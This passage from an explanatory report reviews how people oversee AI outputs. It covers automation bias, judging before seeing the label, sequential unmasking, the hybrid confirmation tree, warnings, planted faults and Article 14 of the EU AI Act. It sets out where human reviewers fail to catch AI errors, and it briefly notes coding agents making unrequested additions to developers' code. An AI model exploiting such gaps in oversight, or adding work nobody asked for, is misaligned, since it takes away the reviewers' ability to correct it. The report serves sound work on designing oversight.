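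Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

Interviews show only what people remember or are willing to admit. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) also watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. Some followed the agent's reasoning and file changes, while others planned the next task or watched YouTube while they waited. One developer counted how many tests passed, then tried the new feature by hand. Another looked for "the gap between my intent and the result". Both relied on evidence other than the agent's summary. Park and colleagues also analysed online discussions, in which developers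 described checking for duplicated code and unrequested additions.

These checks are easier when the task is small. The developers in the interviews mostly gave their agents short, simple jobs, so a glance at the work in progress or a review of the result was often enough. By the summer of 2026, a developer in one of the online discussions was describing agents that ran "for days without interruption".

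## Review designs that change when and how the label appears

In many of the cases so far, reviewers saw the machine's verdict before forming their own view. An organisation can reverse that order, hide the verdict, replace it with evidence, or change the mix of items reviewers see. All of these changes take time or money, and one of the most accurate designs lets more of the machine's errors through than ordinary advice does.

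### Judging before the label appears

The simplest change is to ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the label. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners in Catalonia for their risk of reoffending. Officials see RisCanvi's rating before confirming or changing it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of the ratings they confirm may be low ones, which the 18% doesn't cover, so these figures alone don't show that officials trust the system blindly.

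In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, while participants could choose high, medium or low. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on another screen. The other group gave their own judgment first.

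| Third case, where the AI was wrong | AI first (76 people) | Judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct, with the AI's rating off the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right much more often than those who had already seen it. Once they saw it, most of their advantage disappeared, and the remaining nine-point difference could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and only 32 were right afterward. Of the 42 who were wrong afterward, only 10 adopted the AI's answer, and the other 32 chose "medium". Counting only confirmed ratings would therefore have shown little automation bias, even though the wrong rating led many people to abandon a correct answer.

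The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. People who judged first gave more accurate ratings of guilt in the three cases that the AI got wrong. After they saw the AI's ratings, 31% of them corrected all three, compared with 30% of those who had seen them first.

Two other experiments, both cited by Agudo and colleagues, had more encouraging results. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing ingredients, people who judged first were better at resisting wrong AI suggestions. In Pesapane's study of breast radiologists, however, the order made little difference to how often they followed altered recommendations.

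The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help. In return, the organisation gets a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the label. The experiments did not use that record, since participants could abandon their first judgment without giving a reason and nobody else saw it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should offer a second opinion after a person has decided, and that another person or a committee should settle any disagreement.

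### Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of the same idea. In linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features and how clear each one is before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the notes, but has to record each change as made after seeing the sample.

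The procedure is meant to stop examiners from working backwards from a clear print to a poor mark. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, after a computer search had returned his print among 20 candidates. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that Mayfield's print had influenced how examiners interpreted unclear details in the mark. If the examiners had made notes before they saw his print, those notes would have shown which details they added afterwards, although the two prints would still have looked unusually alike.

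Agudo's results suggest that writing something down first may not be enough. But an examiner's notes, unlike a one-word verdict, list features that a colleague can check, and a change to them is visible. A fair test would use pairs of prints whose true source the researchers know, and compare examiners who must record and justify changes to their notes with examiners who may change them freely.

Unmasking also requires evidence that reviewers can interpret without the label. An examiner can describe a fingerprint before seeing any candidate, and a radiologist can read a mammogram before switching on the software's marks. Someone grading a language model's proof cannot inspect the proof before seeing the answer, but they could first write down what a correct proof would have to establish.

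### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. When there are two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed items.

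*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. The ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people's unaided answers in every possible way and calculating what each pair would have decided with the AI. The tree was more accurate than the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

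The tree did better mainly because people who receive advice rarely change their minds. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who received the AI's advice | Tiebreaker who had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided against the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The AI was right in 77% of cases, so accepting its correct answers raised the tree's accuracy more than accepting its errors lowered it. But when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Tiebreakers did badly on these cases partly because items that mislead an AI often mislead people too, as happened with Edakoth's face reviewers.

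Based on these averages, the tree prevents about eight wrong rejections of the AI in every 100 cases but lets through about three more AI errors. Ordinary advice is therefore better if accepting a wrong AI verdict does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for an organisation that wants people in the process specifically to catch the AI's errors.

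Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap in accuracy. Of 16 further comparisons in which the advice came with an explanation, the tree was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The last three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time.

Other research supports the general idea of combining separate judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate, because the people and the AI systems made different errors that cancelled out.

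#### Reviewers who cannot judge the item alone

The hotel reviews resemble the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, since the AI was good at the task and the people were close to guessing. Let p be the accuracy of each person working alone and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. Then

accuracy of the tree = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The tree is right if both people would be right, or if one of them would be and the AI is too. It overturns a wrong AI verdict only if both people are right, which has probability p², and a right verdict only if both are wrong. A little algebra shows that it is more accurate than the AI alone only if

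a / (1 − a) < [p / (1 − p)]²

In words, the AI's odds of being right must be lower than the square of each person's odds.

| Accuracy of each person alone | Wrong AI verdicts overturned | Right AI verdicts overturned | The tree beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 16% | 69% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 99% |

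Two people who are guessing overturn a quarter of the AI's verdicts, regardless of whether those verdicts are correct, so they would reduce an AI's accuracy from 95% to 72.5%. Participants in Recchia's first group were right 55% of the time before they talked to GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly. A tree made from their first answers would have scored about 67%, while they reached 71% by questioning the model.

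With the tree, reviewers therefore no longer need to know when to trust the AI, but they do need to be able to answer the question. An organisation could help them by splitting a hard question into parts they can answer, or by giving them evidence without the verdict, which helped the raters who checked Gemini's sentences. It can also reserve its best reviewers for the ties. In *Beyond AI advice*, people did better with the tree than with advice if the other person had medium or high ability, but worse if the other person was among the weakest.

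### Support without a recommendation

An AI can also help by laying out evidence and leaving the conclusion to the person. Benk and Miller compared this approach with several kinds of recommendation in a study of 290 people in Britain. Participants saw puzzles of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and decided whether a particular theme was present in each. GPT-4 produced the AI's material in advance, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%.

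The threshold c in this experiment measures how much evidence people needed to accept that the theme was there, not how much they needed to object to the AI.

| Support from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
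| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Explanations lowered the threshold most, although designers often add them to make people more critical. People who had AI help but no recommendation kept a threshold close to that of people without AI. They improved most between the practice and test rounds at telling real themes from false ones. But they took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, and they were not significantly more accurate. The estimated shift in their threshold was about half that of the recommendation-only group, so the two designs differ less than "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

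A lower threshold is not necessarily worse. Participants started out very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16. If themes were present as often as absent and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best threshold would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved participants closer to it. In a forensic laboratory, where a false match can help convict an innocent person, the original caution would be worth keeping.

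Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. They were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different, so knowledge did not make people more cautious overall. Showing that it gave no protection would require comparing how far a recommendation moved the thresholds of people with more and less knowledge. The mammography experiments, in which experience gave partial protection, are better evidence about professionals.

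### Warning messages

Warnings appeal to developers and regulators because they cost almost nothing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified 60 tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, and an AI label above each sample read "positive" or "negative". The label was always wrong for one type of sample, which made up ten of the 60. The table gives the share of those ten that participants misclassified.

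| Experiment and warning | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1: the same fact, as "80% … are correct" | 20% | 29% | – |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the only reliable difference was between people told about the 20% error rate and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the session. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference when the third experiment repeated the second with other people. In the third experiment, people without AI got nearly all of these samples right, while people who saw the same cells under a false label got about a third wrong, so there was much room for improvement.

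Ignorance of the AI's faults can't explain this. In the third experiment, more than four in five of the people with AI reported noticing errors, and both groups put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Skitka's students relied on their computer even though they underestimated its reliability. A general warning, like the notice that all the Iranian target entries needed updating, does not help people find the faulty item.

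The warning did have a more lasting benefit. When the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning went on to misclassify 24% of the same type of sample, as if they had learned the AI's mistake. People who had been warned misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6% error rate of people who had never had AI help. On another type of sample that was about as hard, but that the AI classified correctly, people made errors 13% of the time without the AI and 3% to 5% with it.

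### Planted items and rare faults

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. This prevalence effect matters for oversight because an AI's faults become rarer as it improves. Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting makes a wrong answer more likely when most people are wrong about an item.

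Their remedy was to change the images people get feedback on. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by classifying medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and the 290 annotators learned after each of these whether they had been right. The other two-thirds were the images that needed classifying, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. Among the images with known answers, the cancerous share was also 20% for some annotators but 50% for others.

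With feedback at the natural rate, annotators missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised a false alarm on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With balanced feedback they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the real work was the same. This looks like a change in their threshold for calling a cell cancerous. At the natural rate, the midpoints of those ranges give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a threshold (c) of about 0.4. That threshold would be ideal if a missed cancer were roughly twice as bad as a false alarm. Balanced feedback is an improvement if a missed cancer is worse than that, as it usually is.

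Epping and colleagues reduced misses further without changing what the annotators saw. They asked some annotators for a probability instead of yes or no, compared the answers with the truth on the known images, and used the comparison to correct the remaining answers, which tended to be too low. With feedback at the natural rate, groups of nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups with corrected probabilities missed about 9% and raised false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells.

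The annotators saw no AI verdicts, so the experiment does not show that the method works on people who check a machine's labels. But an organisation could easily adapt the procedure by planting known errors among the AI's real outputs, as the military could with its target list, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would help estimate how many errors reviewers catch and keep errors common enough that reviewers expect them.

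The estimate depends on which kinds of errors are planted. Beck's annotators caught most wrong digits but few of the values that broke the task's definitions, so a test that planted only wrong digits would have greatly overstated how many errors they caught. A precise estimate also requires many planted items. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted items also add to the workload. If a third of the items are planted, reviewers have to check 50% more items to complete the same amount of real work.

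### When the pair does worse than the better partner alone

Sceptics can reply that most of this effort goes into fixing combinations of humans and AI that should not exist. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned in the first section, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread between individual results.

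| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two results show the pattern. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

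The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself.

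These averages are strong evidence against assuming that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone, but weaker evidence against the designs in this section. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, the arrangement that the other designs try to replace. Only three of the experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

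The comparison is also hard to apply in practice. An experimenter can work out afterwards whether the people or the AI did better, but an organisation has to choose beforehand, often for new kinds of item where nobody has measured either. There are also reasons to have a reviewer other than average performance. In the invented batch from the first section, the reviewer who never objected had the highest accuracy but caught no errors. If a few of the AI's errors would be disastrous, an organisation may reasonably accept a lower average to catch more of them, provided it can show that its reviewers do catch them.

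### When there is too much to review

Every design here assumes that the reviewer has time to use it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that in some fields this will stop being true. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a year, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' total time. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Beyond that point, reviewers must skip items or examine each one less thoroughly, and review becomes nominal, a signature without an examination behind it. If the load grows by a fraction g each year and capacity stays at s times the initial load, the limit arrives after

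t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load offsets only 11.4. Slowing the growth helps more, so Naito proposes limits on how much people can submit. The limits would be based on countable features, such as length and number of references, so that nobody has to judge the content first.

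Some evidence supports the mechanism. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The growth rates, however, are assumptions, and the argument applies only where anyone can submit, errors have serious consequences, a person or organisation is accountable for them, and no mechanical check can establish whether an item is correct. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. A hospital's mammograms do not, because the number of patients limits the number of images, and neither does software that good tests can check.

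The Minab strikes don't fit either, since the military decided how many targets to attack. But they suggest that an organisation can choose to exceed its capacity, even without a surge in outside submissions. A second AI check, such as the one Palantir later added to Maven, increases capacity only if people can safely leave some items to it.

The same argument applies to the other designs, because they add to reviewers' workload. If a tiebreaker has to review a third of the items, and planted items make up a third of everyone's work, the load per real item doubles. At 30% annual growth, the organisation would reach its limit 2.6 years sooner. An organisation already close to its limit may do better to review a random sample properly. It would miss most individual errors, but it would learn how common they are and could stop using a system that made too many.

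### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard or override that output. It does not prescribe an order of judgment, a way of displaying results or a minimum rate of catching errors. Vicente and Matute point out that the law does not specify what adequate supervision consists of. The requirement on automation bias concerns awareness, and their third experiment suggests that awareness can do little while the wrong label is still on the screen.

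Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. These include many of the settings where a false match does the most harm. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

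Whether reviewers judge separately matters a great deal. At the software's strictest setting, Edakoth's untrained reviewers accepted 21% of false matches and rejected a third of true ones. The table applies those rates to several rules, assuming that reviewers' errors are independent except where one reviewer copies the other.

| Rule for acting on a match | False matches acted on | True matches acted on |
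|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms | 21% | 67% |
| Two reviewers confirm separately | 4% | 44% |
| Two reviewers confirm, but the second copies the first | 21% | 67% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 38% | 89% |

Requiring two separate confirmations stops most false matches but also loses more than half of the true ones. The tree keeps more true matches but lets more false ones through, because it counts the software's match as a vote and needs only one person to agree. In practice, two reviewers' decisions would probably be partly correlated, since a pair of faces that fools one person is likely to fool another. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, requiring a second confirmation may add little.

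These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the resulting regulation gives the Act's eight listed categories of high-risk use, including biometrics, until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight duties did not change. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act*, also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time. Regulators could use some of that time to find out which forms of oversight catch errors.

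The table pairs each design with the step it mainly protects in the formula from the first section. An assigned challenger, such as the red team proposed after the Kabul strike, would belong with the designs that protect reporting.

| Design | Step it mainly protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment before the label | Looking | The final answer can still move towards a wrong label |
| Sequential unmasking | Recognising | The evidence must make sense before the comparison |
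| Hybrid confirmation tree | Reporting, because any disagreement goes to another person automatically | Reviewers who cannot answer the question alone, and errors that fool people and AI alike |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Recognising | Slower, with no proven gain in accuracy in the puzzle experiment |
| Warnings | Reporting | They cast the same doubt on every item |
| Planted faults with feedback | Looking and reporting | More false alarms, and planted faults may be unlike real ones |
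| Two separate confirmations | Recognising | Many correct outputs rejected, and little gain if one reviewer copies the other |
| Limits on volume | Looking | More time does not supply missing knowledge |
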